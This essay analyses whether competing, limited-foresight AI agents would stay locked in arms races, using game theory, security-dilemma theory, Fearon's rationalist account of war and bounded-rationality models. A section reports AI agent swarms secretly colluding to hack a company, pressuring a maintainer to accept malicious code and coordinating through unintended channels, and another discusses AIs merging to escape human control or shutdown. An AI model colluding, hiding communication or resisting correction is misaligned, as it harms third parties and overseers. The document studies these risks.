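# Competition among many limited AI agents that cannot fully foresee one another's actions

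## Limited foresight, arms races and strategic stability

An arms race is a competition in which each side keeps committing more resources mainly because the others do. The term comes from military rivalry between states, but it also applies to competition in areas such as advertising and trading speed. An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal with little supervision. Some writers expect that many competing AI agents, unable to fully foresee one another's actions, would remain in an arms race because no agent could ever compute or observe enough to make restraint safe.

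Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of advanced agents are still rare but already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to military commanders. They expect many more, partly because agents that adapt on their own have an advantage over systems that keep a human in the loop. An agent can serve its own user faithfully and still end up in conflict with someone else's agent. They define conflict as any outcome for which some alternative would have left at least one party better off and nobody worse off. An arms race fits this definition whenever all the competitors would have done better by spending less.

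### Three limits on foresight

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that a theory of choice should fit the information and computing capacity that decision-makers actually have (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). In keeping with this idea, a limited agent is a decision-maker whose finite computing time, memory and information prevent it from working out every consequence of its choices. Computing time limits how many possibilities it can examine before it must act. Memory limits how much of the past, or of an unfinished calculation, it can hold, and information limits what it can base its calculations on. These shortages can impair foresight in three ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

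An agent with a short horizon plans only a fixed number of moves ahead. Suppose a shop's pricing program looks one week ahead, and a rival shop takes ten days to respond to a price cut. The program calculates a week of extra sales and cuts the price. It leaves out the rival's matching cut and the thinner margins that follow for both shops, even if it has a perfect record of the rival's past behavior.

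An agent with a poor model of its rival has a different problem, because it does not know how the rival decides and cannot compute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them on the far side. One bridge is safe, another has falling rocks that kill one crosser in ten, and the third has cobras that kill one in five. The safe bridge looks best, so the fugitive expects the pursuer to wait there and considers the rocks instead. But the pursuer can follow the same reasoning, which gives the fugitive a reason to choose the cobras, and the pursuer can anticipate that too. Both know the dangers and have only one move to plan, but neither can determine the other's choice this way, because each prediction has to include the other side's prediction of it.

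Late observation means that an agent learns of its rival's actions only after a delay. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, gives a Cold War example. In the summer of 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the United States examined a plan for a nuclear first strike. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, learned of this only in early 1962, and the news seems to have been one reason he deployed missiles to Cuba. Better planning in Moscow would not have brought the news sooner. More computing power can lengthen an agent's planning horizon and may improve its model of the rival, but it does little to reduce delays in observation.

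### The vocabulary of games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Any such situation counts as a game. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for one player, and a best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the others. The players are in equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) when every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so none of them gains by changing its own strategy alone. They may still all gain by changing together, and this causes much of the trouble with arms races.

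In some equilibria, players choose at random with particular odds instead of making a fixed choice. Suppose the pursuer in the bridge example does not care whether a bullet, a rock or a snake kills the fugitive. In equilibrium, the fugitive then takes the safe bridge about 30 per cent of the time, the bridge with falling rocks 33 per cent and the bridge with cobras 37 per cent, and survives about six times in ten whichever bridge the pursuer watches. The pursuer can calculate these odds too and still not know which bridge the fugitive will take today. Failing to predict a rival's next move therefore does not prove that anyone lacks computing power.

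Backward induction solves a game that has a known last move. The player works out what everyone would do at that move, takes the result as given, and works back one move at a time to the present. The method relies on common knowledge of rationality, which means that every player is rational, knows that the others are, knows that they know it, and so on. The Encyclopedia.com article *Game Theory* lists this among the field's standard assumptions, along with common knowledge of the game's structure. It adds that players can predict a particular equilibrium only if they have enough information to infer one another's choices. Limited agents will often lack that information. An agent with a short horizon may not see as far as the last move, in which case it cannot start backward induction, and an agent with a poor model of its rival has no good reason to assume that the rival reasons as it does.

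### Races, fear and stability

An arms race can be steady, with effort settling above the level the competitors would jointly choose, or runaway, with effort growing without limit. Suppose two agents each spend 10 units plus half of what the other spent last time. Their spending rises towards 20 units each and levels off. Half of that money is wasted if spending 10 each would have left them in the same relative position. If each agent instead adds all of what the other spent, spending goes from 10 to 20 to 30 and keeps rising until one agent's budget runs out.

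An arms race can start without an aggressor. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the classic account of why, starts from the observation that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. This is the security dilemma, and it leads the others to respond in kind. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But a navy strong enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British thought it was aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were half right, but they often overlooked that their own fleet had been able to threaten German trade and colonies all along.

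Strategic stability is the condition in which no side gains by striking first (crisis stability) or by building up further (arms-race stability). The definition was originally about nuclear weapons, and PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) still uses this two-part version as its baseline, though Acton complains that governments apply the term to almost anything, even general harmony among states. Between programs, a first strike might mean sabotaging a rival's servers or dumping an asset before the rival can sell.

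Acton treats the two parts as one phenomenon at different speeds. A state that fears a nuclear attack in a crisis can fire within minutes, raise the alert level of its forces within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. News that arrives a month late is therefore useless in a crisis that lasts an afternoon, but it may still arrive in time to answer a five-year building programme. Critics of the concept object that states go to war over politics, not over the arrangement of their missiles. Acton agrees and claims only that, once relations have broken down for whatever reason, it is better if nobody feels pressed to shoot first.

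### Two games of restraint and arming

How much foresight matters depends on the payoffs, as two small games show. In both, two agents simultaneously choose whether to restrain themselves or arm. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the rival's.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, the American research institute. Its name comes from a story about two suspects who are interrogated separately, each of whom does better by betraying the other.

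| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets 4 points for arming and 3 for restraint if its rival shows restraint, and 1 for arming and 0 for restraint if its rival arms. Arming is therefore better by one point whatever odds the agent puts on the rival's choice. Both agents arm and get 1 point each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. An agent that knew its rival's next move for certain would do the same, so poor foresight cannot cause the race in a single round of this game.

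The stag hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau, changes two things: mutual restraint is now everyone's favourite outcome, and arming is a safer fallback.

| Stag hunt | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose an agent gets 4 from restraint and 3 from arming if its rival shows restraint, but 0 from restraint and 2 from arming if the rival arms. The agent has to guess which the rival will do. If it puts the chance that the rival arms at one in ten, restraint is worth 3.6 on average and arming 2.9. At an even chance, restraint is worth 2 and arming 2.5. Arming is the better choice once the chance exceeds one in three, so an agent with a poor model of its rival can start an arms race that neither side wants.

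Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both equilibria of the stag hunt. Once both sides have armed, neither gains by disarming alone, even if both regret the expense. New Paradigms Forum's *Strategic Stability and the Global Race for Technology Leadership* loosely compares strategic stability to a military Nash equilibrium. The comparison is a useful warning that a stable arrangement can also be expensive.

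Jervis lists reasons why a hunter might abandon a stag hunt even when everyone prefers to catch the stag. The hunter may fear that another hunter does not understand the situation, cannot resist chasing a passing rabbit, or doubts a third member of the party. Voicing these fears makes desertion more likely, because it gives the others more reason to expect it. When a single desertion spoils the hunt, a large group can be likely to fail even if each member is fairly dependable. If ten hunters each have a 95 per cent chance of staying at their posts, independently of one another, the chance that all ten stay is only about 60 per cent.

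The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are easy to confuse. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it gained a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Britain was much worse off. If both built, the advantages cancelled out and Britain was left with the expense. The memorandum favoured building but did not mention the outcome in which neither side built. Without knowing how Britain valued that outcome, nobody can tell which of the two games it faced.

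Current writing about the contest between the United States and China to build the most powerful AI contains the same disagreement. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the contest is instead a trust dilemma, a type of stag hunt. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, say it can be either, depending on whether the prize for finishing first outweighs the danger that rushing poses to everyone.

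Real rivals rarely face one simultaneous choice, and *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Suppose instead that two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no known last round, and that each restrains until it learns that the other has armed, then arms for good. If the rival notices at once, arming earns one extra point now and loses two in every later round, so an agent that looks two rounds ahead prefers restraint, while one that looks only one round ahead arms. If the rival notices only after the fifth round, arming earns five extra points before the punishment begins, and an agent needs a horizon of eight rounds to prefer restraint. Late observation and a short horizon each make the effect of the other worse. Abraham and colleagues argue that, between states, a threat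 of punishment works only if each side can detect that the other has broken the bargain.

More foresight does not always help, though. If the same two agents have a known last round and common knowledge of rationality, their bargain fails by backward induction. Both arm in the last round because they have no future cooperation to protect. Restraint in the round before therefore gains them nothing, so both arm then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

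An agent can also get by with less foresight if it can survive being wrong. Jervis argues that when a state would lose little by holding back while a rival arms, it can wait to see what the rival does and then respond, rather than having to guess. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because the sea gave it time to respond, whereas Austria, with strong powers on every side, could not. American officials later disagreed about whether their country could afford to wait when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country could withstand the Soviet Union getting ahead for a while, but advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

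## The argument that arms races would continue among AI agents, and the objections

The claim that AI agents would stay in arms races resembles an earlier one about enhanced humans. In *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, the political scientist McIntosh (2010) considers technologies that might make people stronger, cleverer or longer-lived, from genetic engineering to tiny machines in the brain. McIntosh expects states, companies and individuals to adopt them, partly for fear of falling behind. DARPA, the American military's research agency, had a programme that aimed to keep soldiers mentally sharp for at least 96 hours without sleep. An army that might face such soldiers would want the same ability for its own, even if its generals had ethical objections.

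Uncertainty adds to the pressure because no group can know whether another will use the technology to gain an advantage, so each has reason to act as if the worst might happen. People could use the same tools to make themselves more cooperative or less aggressive, but McIntosh expects that those who refused would have an advantage over those who agreed: "In a world of sheep, the wolves rule." An elite that tried to tame everyone else would fail too, because its members would probably compete with one another.

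McIntosh thinks political rivalries would survive a technological singularity, although some people hope it would end them. A singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than humans improve themselves so fast that the world changes almost beyond recognition. McIntosh expects the new minds, biological or electronic, to carry traces of the people and rivalries that produced them, and greater intelligence to make attacks harder to recognise. After an economic collapse, a government might be unable to tell whether it had suffered bad luck or an attack by an adversary that could plan several moves ahead.

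McIntosh relies mostly on analogy, and one of the historical cases fits the prediction poorly. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union came to accept that each could deter the other. They set up routines to control their own forces and slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. McIntosh answers that the new technologies will spread beyond governments to small groups and individuals, as computing did. McIntosh's pessimism therefore depends heavily on how many competitors there are and how easily another can join.

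### The argument in five premises

Little in this reasoning requires the competitors to be human. An AI agent with something to protect, and no way of knowing what other agents intend, would be in much the same position. For limited agents, the argument has five premises:

1. Many AI agents with different goals will exist, and none will gain enough of a lead to control the rest.
2. Some capabilities give an agent an advantage over rivals that lack them, so an agent that holds back while others arm loses ground.
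3. No agent can compute or observe enough to be sure what its rivals intend.
4. An agent that cannot be sure prepares for the worst, and its preparations alarm its rivals.
5. No agreement or authority will make restraint safe.

If all five hold, the agents keep arming. Becoming more intelligent does not release them, because their rivals become more intelligent too.

The first premise is usually defended on the grounds that research tends to get harder as it advances. If each improvement in an AI makes the next one more difficult, no single system is likely to get far ahead of the others. But slow progress does not guarantee that there will be many agents. Industries that are expensive to enter often end up with three or four firms, and three agents can watch one another far more easily than a thousand can.

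The third and fourth premises depend on which game the agents are playing, and McIntosh's wolves and sheep could be playing either of two. If an animal does best as the only wolf among sheep, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Certainty that all the others are sheep would then only make it safer to be a wolf, and hidden intentions would have nothing to do with the arms race. If each animal would rather be a sheep as long as all the others are, the game is a stag hunt, and uncertainty about the others matters.

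Even in a stag hunt, uncertainty about a rival is not enough to make arming the better choice. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent should arm only if it thinks its rival's chance of arming is above one in three. That threshold is based on a payoff of 0 for an agent that restrains itself while its rival arms. If that payoff were 1.5, the threshold would rise to two in three. Good backups and spare computing capacity can raise this payoff, so an agent that has them can tolerate a lot of doubt about its neighbours.

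### Whether better information would end the race

An optimist can reply that more capable agents would gradually get better at making and enforcing deals. They would also agree more closely about how much damage a conflict would do, and understand one another's circumstances well enough to see why a rival was nervous. People already work hard to avoid destructive conflicts, and AI agents would have better tools for it.

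But a security dilemma can survive full knowledge of the consequences. Both players in a stag hunt may know the payoffs exactly, agree that mutual arming is a waste, and still arm because neither knows the other's intentions, which are easy to keep secret. Better technology improves both monitoring and hiding. A satellite could photograph a missile silo in the 1970s because the silo was a large hole in a fixed place, whereas a cyberweapon is a file that its owner can keep on any computer.

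An optimist can accept all of this and still argue that monitoring will improve faster than hiding. The main hope is automated arms inspection. States resist human inspectors partly because an inspector who tours a weapons plant may leave with its secrets. A program could inspect the plant, report only whether the owner was keeping to the agreed limit, and then erase itself. But both sides would have to trust the program, which might be no easier than trusting each other.

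Hidden intentions also matter less when arming takes longer. A rival that learns early of a slow building programme, like those Acton describes, can respond without knowing why anyone wanted the weapons, so prompt observation makes up for a poor model of the other side. But a monthly inspection is useless if arming means copying a program onto ten thousand rented machines overnight, so the pessimist's case is much stronger for software than for missiles.

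Pessimists and optimists also disagree about which agents competition favours. Pessimists expect it to weed out agents that hold back, while optimists expect it to favour agents that are patient as well as eager for resources, because those that waste what they have will fall behind. Patience should discourage arms races, since an agent that cares about later rounds has more to lose from starting one. But a patient agent that cannot plan far ahead may still fail to foresee damaging retaliation, and some agents may find that the quickest way to gain resources is to take another agent's.

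### Why rational parties fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tries to explain why rational leaders would fight when fighting destroys things they could have shared. For example, two agents dispute a stock of computer chips worth 100 units. The first has a 60% chance of winning a fight, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. On average, a fight would leave the first agent with 50 units (60 minus 10) and the second with 30 (40 minus 10). Both would therefore do better with any peaceful division that gives the first agent between 50 and 70 units.

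More generally, let *p* be the first side's chance of winning, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two sides' costs of fighting as fractions of the prize. Both sides do better than fighting if the first side gets a share between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. Such a share exists if fighting costs something, the parties can divide the prize, and neither enjoys gambling for its own sake.

Fearon's first explanation for why the two sides miss this range is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and each has a motive to exaggerate to get a bigger share. In 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese military gave itself an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not explain its confidence without revealing its plans.

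A second explanation is that the parties cannot bind themselves to a bargain. Suppose an agent has a nine in ten chance of winning a war against its neighbour. To avoid the losses from fighting, they could agree to roll a ten-sided die, with the neighbour keeping its property only if the die shows a zero. But if the die does show a zero, the stronger agent can still go to war, with the same chance of winning. The neighbour would keep its property once in a hundred times under this agreement, against once in ten if it simply fought, so it refuses to roll, even though both agents know all the odds. A similar problem arises when one side is growing stronger. It cannot credibly promise to be gentle later, so the other may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

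Fearon also considers prizes that the parties cannot divide, such as a throne. He doubts that such prizes explain many wars, because one side can usually compensate the other with money or another concession.

Only some of these causes would persist among limited agents. Indivisible prizes should trouble them least, since they can divide money and computing time into very small amounts. Private information would remain a problem, and a poor model of the rival would make it worse, because an agent might disclose everything about itself and still be too complicated for its rival to understand. Agents would also still be unable to make binding promises, because more foresight does not remove the temptation to break a promise, and that temptation is stronger when rivals are slow to notice.

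Limits on computing add a cause of conflict that Fearon treats as outside a strictly rational account. Two sides with exactly the same facts may reach different conclusions about who would win. In the dispute over chips, suppose the first agent calculates that it would win eight times in ten, while the second thinks it would win six times in ten. The first will accept no less than 70 units and the second no less than 50, but there are only 100 to divide, so they fight even though neither has hidden anything. Errors can also make agreement easier. If each agent thinks it would win only four times in ten, each will settle for 30, which leaves 40 units to spare. Computing limits cause fights when the agents are overconfident, and more calculation will prevent those fights only if it brings the two estimates closer together.

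Fearon wrote about war, but the same puzzle applies to arms races. An agreement for both sides to spend less while keeping the same balance of power would face the same problems, because each side could keep secrets from the other and break its promises.

### Merging instead of racing

Two agents that merged into one would no longer have to rely on each other's promises. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but find it harder to keep everyone in the larger company working for its owners. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive to AIs than to companies, since two AIs could create a third to act for both.

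A later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, describes how AI agents might avoid an arms race by combining their utility functions. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number that represents how much an agent wants it. The agents would build a new AI that pursues a compromise between their utility functions, then hand over their resources to it. The savings could be large. If two agents have 100 units of resources each and use 40 of them to guard against each other, each has 60 left for its own goals. If they merge, the new AI has all 200 units available for their goals, so any split that gives each agent's goals more than 60 is better for both than the race.

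Peace among AIs that merge might be bad for everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would use laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that humans could live comfortably under the same laws. *Strategic implications* objects that AIs able to merge would not need laws for this. The post also points to a difficulty for safety research. An AI that lets humans shut it down or change it apparently could not merge with one that refuses such control. If merging is a competitive advantage, the AIs that humans can control would lack it and would remain in the arms race while the others made peace.

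The most common objection to merging is that many AIs may have no explicit utility function to combine. In a neural network, whatever functions as a goal may be spread across millions of parameters that also have other functions. Supporters of the merging thesis answer that the AIs could negotiate the design of a joint successor without specifying either side's goals exactly. They also argue that AIs whose goals are easy to isolate would be able to merge, and would therefore outcompete the others. This second argument assumes that the benefits of merging outweigh whatever an AI loses by keeping its goals separate and simple.

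Agreeing on how to "combine their utility functions" is harder for the two agents than it sounds. An obvious method is to add the two functions with equal weights. But if each unit of resources produces 3 points for the first agent's goal and only 1 for the second's, however much either has already received, the merged AI gets the highest total by spending all 200 units on the first goal. The second agent can demand a larger weight, but once its weight passes three-quarters of the total, the merged AI spends everything on the second goal. A fair division needs an extra rule, such as a fixed budget for each goal, and the agents may disagree about that rule as much as they did about the resources.

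Agents also need to prove to one another that they will cooperate. An AI can show a rival its source code, which humans can't do with their thoughts, and formal results show that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma. But the rival has to know that the code it sees is the code that will run. A program can also leave a copy of itself elsewhere, which makes it harder to punish than a person, who has one body and lives in one place.

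The agents might get around some of this by building the successor where both can watch and handing over their resources a little at a time. If one stopped contributing, the other would not lose much. The last step is awkward because both original AIs have to shut down, and neither can easily rule out that the other has left a hidden copy.

Even successful mergers would not necessarily end arms races, because the merged agents could race against each other. The European powers divided up much of Africa in the late nineteenth century with little fighting among themselves, but they went to war with one another in 1914. Agents' ability to coordinate is also likely to grow gradually. Current AIs cannot merge in Dai's sense, and a long period in which agents can form alliances but not reliable unions might resemble the history of states.

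### Agents that cooperate against someone else

Hammond and colleagues, in recent work on groups of AI agents, treat conflict, which includes arms races, as only one of three ways a group can go wrong. The others are miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals fail to work together, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when people don't want them to. The merging of AIs at human expense would be closer to collusion.

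Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, several of which correspond to steps in the argument for continued races. Two of them, information asymmetries (differences in what agents know) and commitment problems (difficulty making credible promises), appear in Fearon's account. A third is selection pressures, the ways training and competition favour some behaviours over others. The rest are network effects, emergent agency (a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack), new security weaknesses and destabilising dynamics.

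McIntosh's argument leaves out destabilising dynamics, in which agents that adapt to one another can create feedback loops that none of them intended. If two programs are each instructed to keep 10 per cent more servers than the other, they will buy servers until the money runs out. Neither acts from fear or any view of the other's intentions, so an arms race can continue even where the premises about uncertainty and preparing for the worst do not apply.

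In several incidents in 2026, AI agents cooperated at other people's expense. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company, and Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code. In August, OpenAI researchers told the Black Hat security conference that their agents had coordinated through channels not intended for that purpose. This coordination is a reason to doubt that agents built alike would compete.

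These incidents are evidence against the assumption that many agents means many rivals. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies of an AI, so that when one goes wrong, many do. But the agents in the OpenAI swarm came from one developer, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how they would treat a competitor's agents with opposing instructions. The swarm also attacked someone, and outsiders have a new reason to arm when a group can organise an attack.

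### What would test the premises

The premise that there will be many separate rivals needs evidence on two questions. The first is whether the leading AI developers stay close together or one pulls ahead. The second is whether, given conflicting tasks and a private channel where they could make a deal, agents from different developers keep pursuing their own tasks. If they usually join forces, there will be far fewer competitors than agents.

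Researchers could use trading firms' records to test whether competitors that show restraint fall behind. Trading firms have spent heavily on faster connections, and the records could show what happened to firms that chose not to. If the slower firms kept their customers and profits, the pressure to match every rival would be weaker than McIntosh supposes.

To test the premise about hidden intentions, experimenters would have to relax one limit at a time. They could let an agent plan further ahead, show it how its rival decides, or report the rival's moves sooner, and then measure how accurate its predictions are and how much it spends on arms. They should also give its rival the same improvements, since the pessimist claims that the two sides' gains cancel out. The test should use a stag hunt, since better predictions would change nothing in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

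The claim that uncertain agents prepare for the worst is easier to test. An experimenter can ask each agent to estimate the chance that its rival will arm, then compare that estimate with the chance above which arming becomes the better choice. Agents that arm when they put the chance at one in ten, though the payoffs justify arming only above one in three, are more fearful than their situation warrants. Researchers can then use formal models of the security dilemma to examine whether that much fear would die down or spread.

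A test of the premise that no agreement would hold should let agents profit from cheating, hide it for a while, and show false evidence to an inspector. If agents keep their word only when an inspector sees everything immediately, that would support the pessimist, because real inspectors rarely do.

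## Players who look only a few moves ahead

Two fully rational agents that play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times will arm in every round, because of the backward induction described earlier, and finish with 10 points each. Mutual restraint throughout would have given them 30 each. An agent that cannot follow this reasoning might therefore be a safer neighbour. But an agent that cannot see far ahead may also overlook the retaliation that its arming will provoke. Which effect is stronger depends on exactly what the agent cannot do.

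### Machines that cannot count to ten

Game theorists often represent a limited player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. In each state the machine takes a set action, then moves to its next state based on the rival's latest action. A machine with two states can hold off arming until its rival arms, and then stay armed permanently.

When two of these machines meet in the ten-round game, they restrain throughout and get 30 points each. A machine can do better only by arming for the first time in round ten, when its rival has no time left to respond, which would bring 31. Arming first in round nine brings 29, because the rival arms in round ten, and starting earlier brings even less. But every round looks the same while the rival restrains, so a machine needs ten states to arm for the first time in round ten. A machine with only nine must return to an earlier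 state by then, so if it restrained in the first nine rounds, it will also restrain in the tenth.

Restraint is therefore an equilibrium when both machines have at least two states and fewer than ten. Arming in every round is also an equilibrium, so limited memory makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. The game theorist Abraham Neyman published the general result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the intuition also requires each player to know that the other cannot count to the end, to know that the other knows this, and so on.

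Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* shows that in long games, payoffs can come close to those of full cooperation even when the machines have far more states than there are rounds, as long as the number of states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds. But according to *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved in 1994 that if both machines have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states in a game of *n* rounds (512 states for ten rounds), the only equilibrium is to arm every time.

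A modern program passes that threshold easily. A memory of *b* bits can be in 2ᵇ different states, so 512 states take only nine bits. Reaching the threshold for a hundred-round game takes 99 bits, about as much as a computer uses to store a thirteen-letter word. Neyman's result therefore applies to AI agents only if something other than limited memory keeps them from counting rounds.

Players may look only a few moves ahead because using memory lowers their payoff. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) illustrates this with tit-for-tat, a strategy that shows restraint in the first round and then copies the rival's previous action. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to play the same way until the last round and then arm. In a long enough game, any penalty for using memory, however small, outweighs the gain from arming in the last round, so neither player has a reason to count rounds.

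An agent that can count all ten rounds may also meet a rival that cannot, and a slightly limited rival can be a bigger threat to cooperation than a very limited one. Against the two-state machine, the counting agent restrains for nine rounds, arms in the tenth and gets 31 points to the machine's 27. The machine has no better option, because with two states it would have to arm by round two or not at all. But a nine-state machine could arm in round nine and get 29 points instead of 27. The counting agent would then want to arm in round eight, and cooperation would start to unravel.

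### Forecasts that stop at a horizon

Neyman's players have small machines but unlimited foresight, since they choose their machines by comparing how each would do over the whole game. A short horizon is a different limit. The economist Philippe Jehiel gave it an exact form in a model of two agents who take turns, with no last round. Each action stays in force until the same agent's next turn. In the version that Jehiel (1998), in *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria*, sets out, an agent decides in three steps:

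1. For each action it could take now, it forecasts the next *n* moves, including its own.
2. It works out its average payoff over those moves, giving later payoffs less weight if it is impatient, and ignores everything after them.
3. It chooses the action with the highest average.

Two agents are in a limited-forecast equilibrium if both choose actions by forecasting the next few moves and all their forecasts are correct, including forecasts of what would have followed the actions they did not take. Each agent's only limitation is then how far ahead it looks. Jehiel (1995), in *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games*, proved that such an equilibrium always exists when the agents have finitely many actions, and that play in it eventually cycles. Giving the agents more memory does not change the set of equilibria.

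Forecasts can become correct through experience. In Jehiel's account of learning, agents start with a set of forecasting rules and lose confidence in those whose predictions fail. They also make occasional mistakes, which show them what happens after actions that nobody would choose on purpose. Without mistakes, an agent that always armed might never discover that its rival would have responded to restraint by holding back too. Jehiel proves that as mistakes become very rare, the agents almost certainly end up in a limited-forecast equilibrium.

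Applying these definitions to the prisoner's dilemma shows when restraint can last. Suppose each agent looks one move past its own and copies its rival's last move. With the payoffs used so far, copying cannot sustain restraint. After the rival arms, an agent that also arms gets 1 point now and 1 after the rival's next move, or 2 in all. An agent that forgives gets 0 now and 3 after the rival copies its restraint, or 3 in all. Because forgiving earns more, neither agent would carry out its threat to retaliate, so both end up arming.

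If the payoff for mutual arming rises from 1 to 1.8, retaliating brings 3.6 points while forgiving still brings 3, so the threat to retaliate is credible. Arming against a rival that has shown restraint brings 4 points and then 1.8, a total of 5.8, while continued restraint brings 6, so both agents can now keep the peace. The higher payoff for mutual arming makes peace possible because it gives each agent a reason to retaliate.

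If both agents look one move further ahead, cooperation fails again, even though they forecast each other perfectly. Forgiving now brings 0, 3 and 3, a total of 6, while retaliating brings 1.8 three times, a total of 5.4. Each agent would rather forgive, so neither has to fear retaliation, and the only equilibrium left is for both to arm.

Jehiel (2001), in *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, studied repeated games in which each of two agents forecasts both agents' actions over the next few rounds. The agents' assessments of their payoffs also vary at random, to reflect their changing attitudes toward what they cannot predict. Jehiel found that limited foresight can produce cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though it does not do so in general. An agent with no foresight defects.

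An example from Jehiel (2003), in *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning*, shows how an agent with a short horizon can miss the best plan. The agent can take 1 point and stop, or get nothing and continue. If it continues, it can take 2 points and then lose at least half a point, or get nothing while it waits and then collect 2. The best plan is to continue, wait and collect. An agent that sees one move ahead knows from experience that it would wait, but it cannot see what it would do next. It gives equal weight to the two possible endings after waiting, a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, so it values continuing at half a point and takes the 1 point instead. Such an agent could reject an arms agreement whose benefits arrive two stages later.

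Chess and draughts programs have the same problem, because they cannot search to the end of the game. They score each position where the search stops, using features such as how many pieces each side has. If the agent in Jehiel's example gave waiting a score of 2, it would make the best choice without seeing any further. People may do something similar. In *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021) reanalysed 12 experiments and concluded that participants had limited foresight and attached values to the situations they might reach. Those values reflected a dislike of unequal outcomes and turned the prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt.

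### Guessing what others will guess

An agent with only one move to make can also fall short if it follows only a few steps of reasoning about its rival's choice. Economists study this with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

In the theory of level-*k* reasoning, a level-0 player does not reason about the others and might pick any number, which makes the average level-0 guess 50. Each higher level best responds to the level just below. A level-1 player therefore guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3, a level-2 player guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general, a level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0, which players reach only if the reasoning never stops.

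In a variation called a cognitive hierarchy, players expect the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. If a level-2 player expects 40 per cent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1, it expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7 instead of 22.2. The formula in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) covers both theories, which differ in how much weight players give to the levels further below their own.

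*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that the average first guess in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments was 36.7. Many guesses fell between 22 and 33, which corresponds to one or two steps of reasoning. Against such a group, the winning number is about 24.5, so a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would probably lose. The aim is to reason one step further than the others, so a player who doesn't know how far the others reason cannot tell when to stop.

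### Shallow reasoning in a contest of effort

In the steady arms race described earlier, each agent spends 10 units plus half of its rival's spending, and both end up at 20. This becomes a similar game if the agents must choose at the same time, each responding to what it expects its rival to spend.

If a level-0 agent spends nothing, a level-1 agent spends 10, a level-2 agent 15 and a level-3 agent 17.5. Shallow reasoning keeps spending down here, and two level-1 agents happen to choose the amount that is best for both. But if rumours of a huge secret programme lead agents to start from a naive expectation of 60, level-1 agents spend 40, level-2 agents 30 and level-3 agents 25, so shallow reasoning makes the race worse. The effect depends on whether the naive expectation is below or above the equilibrium.

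In other contests, a strong rival discourages effort. If each agent wants to spend 30 units minus half of what it expects its rival to spend, the equilibrium is again 20. Level-1 agents expect their rival to spend nothing, so they spend 30, which is above the equilibrium, while level-2 agents expect their rival to spend 30 and so spend only 15. An extra step of reasoning can therefore raise or lower spending.

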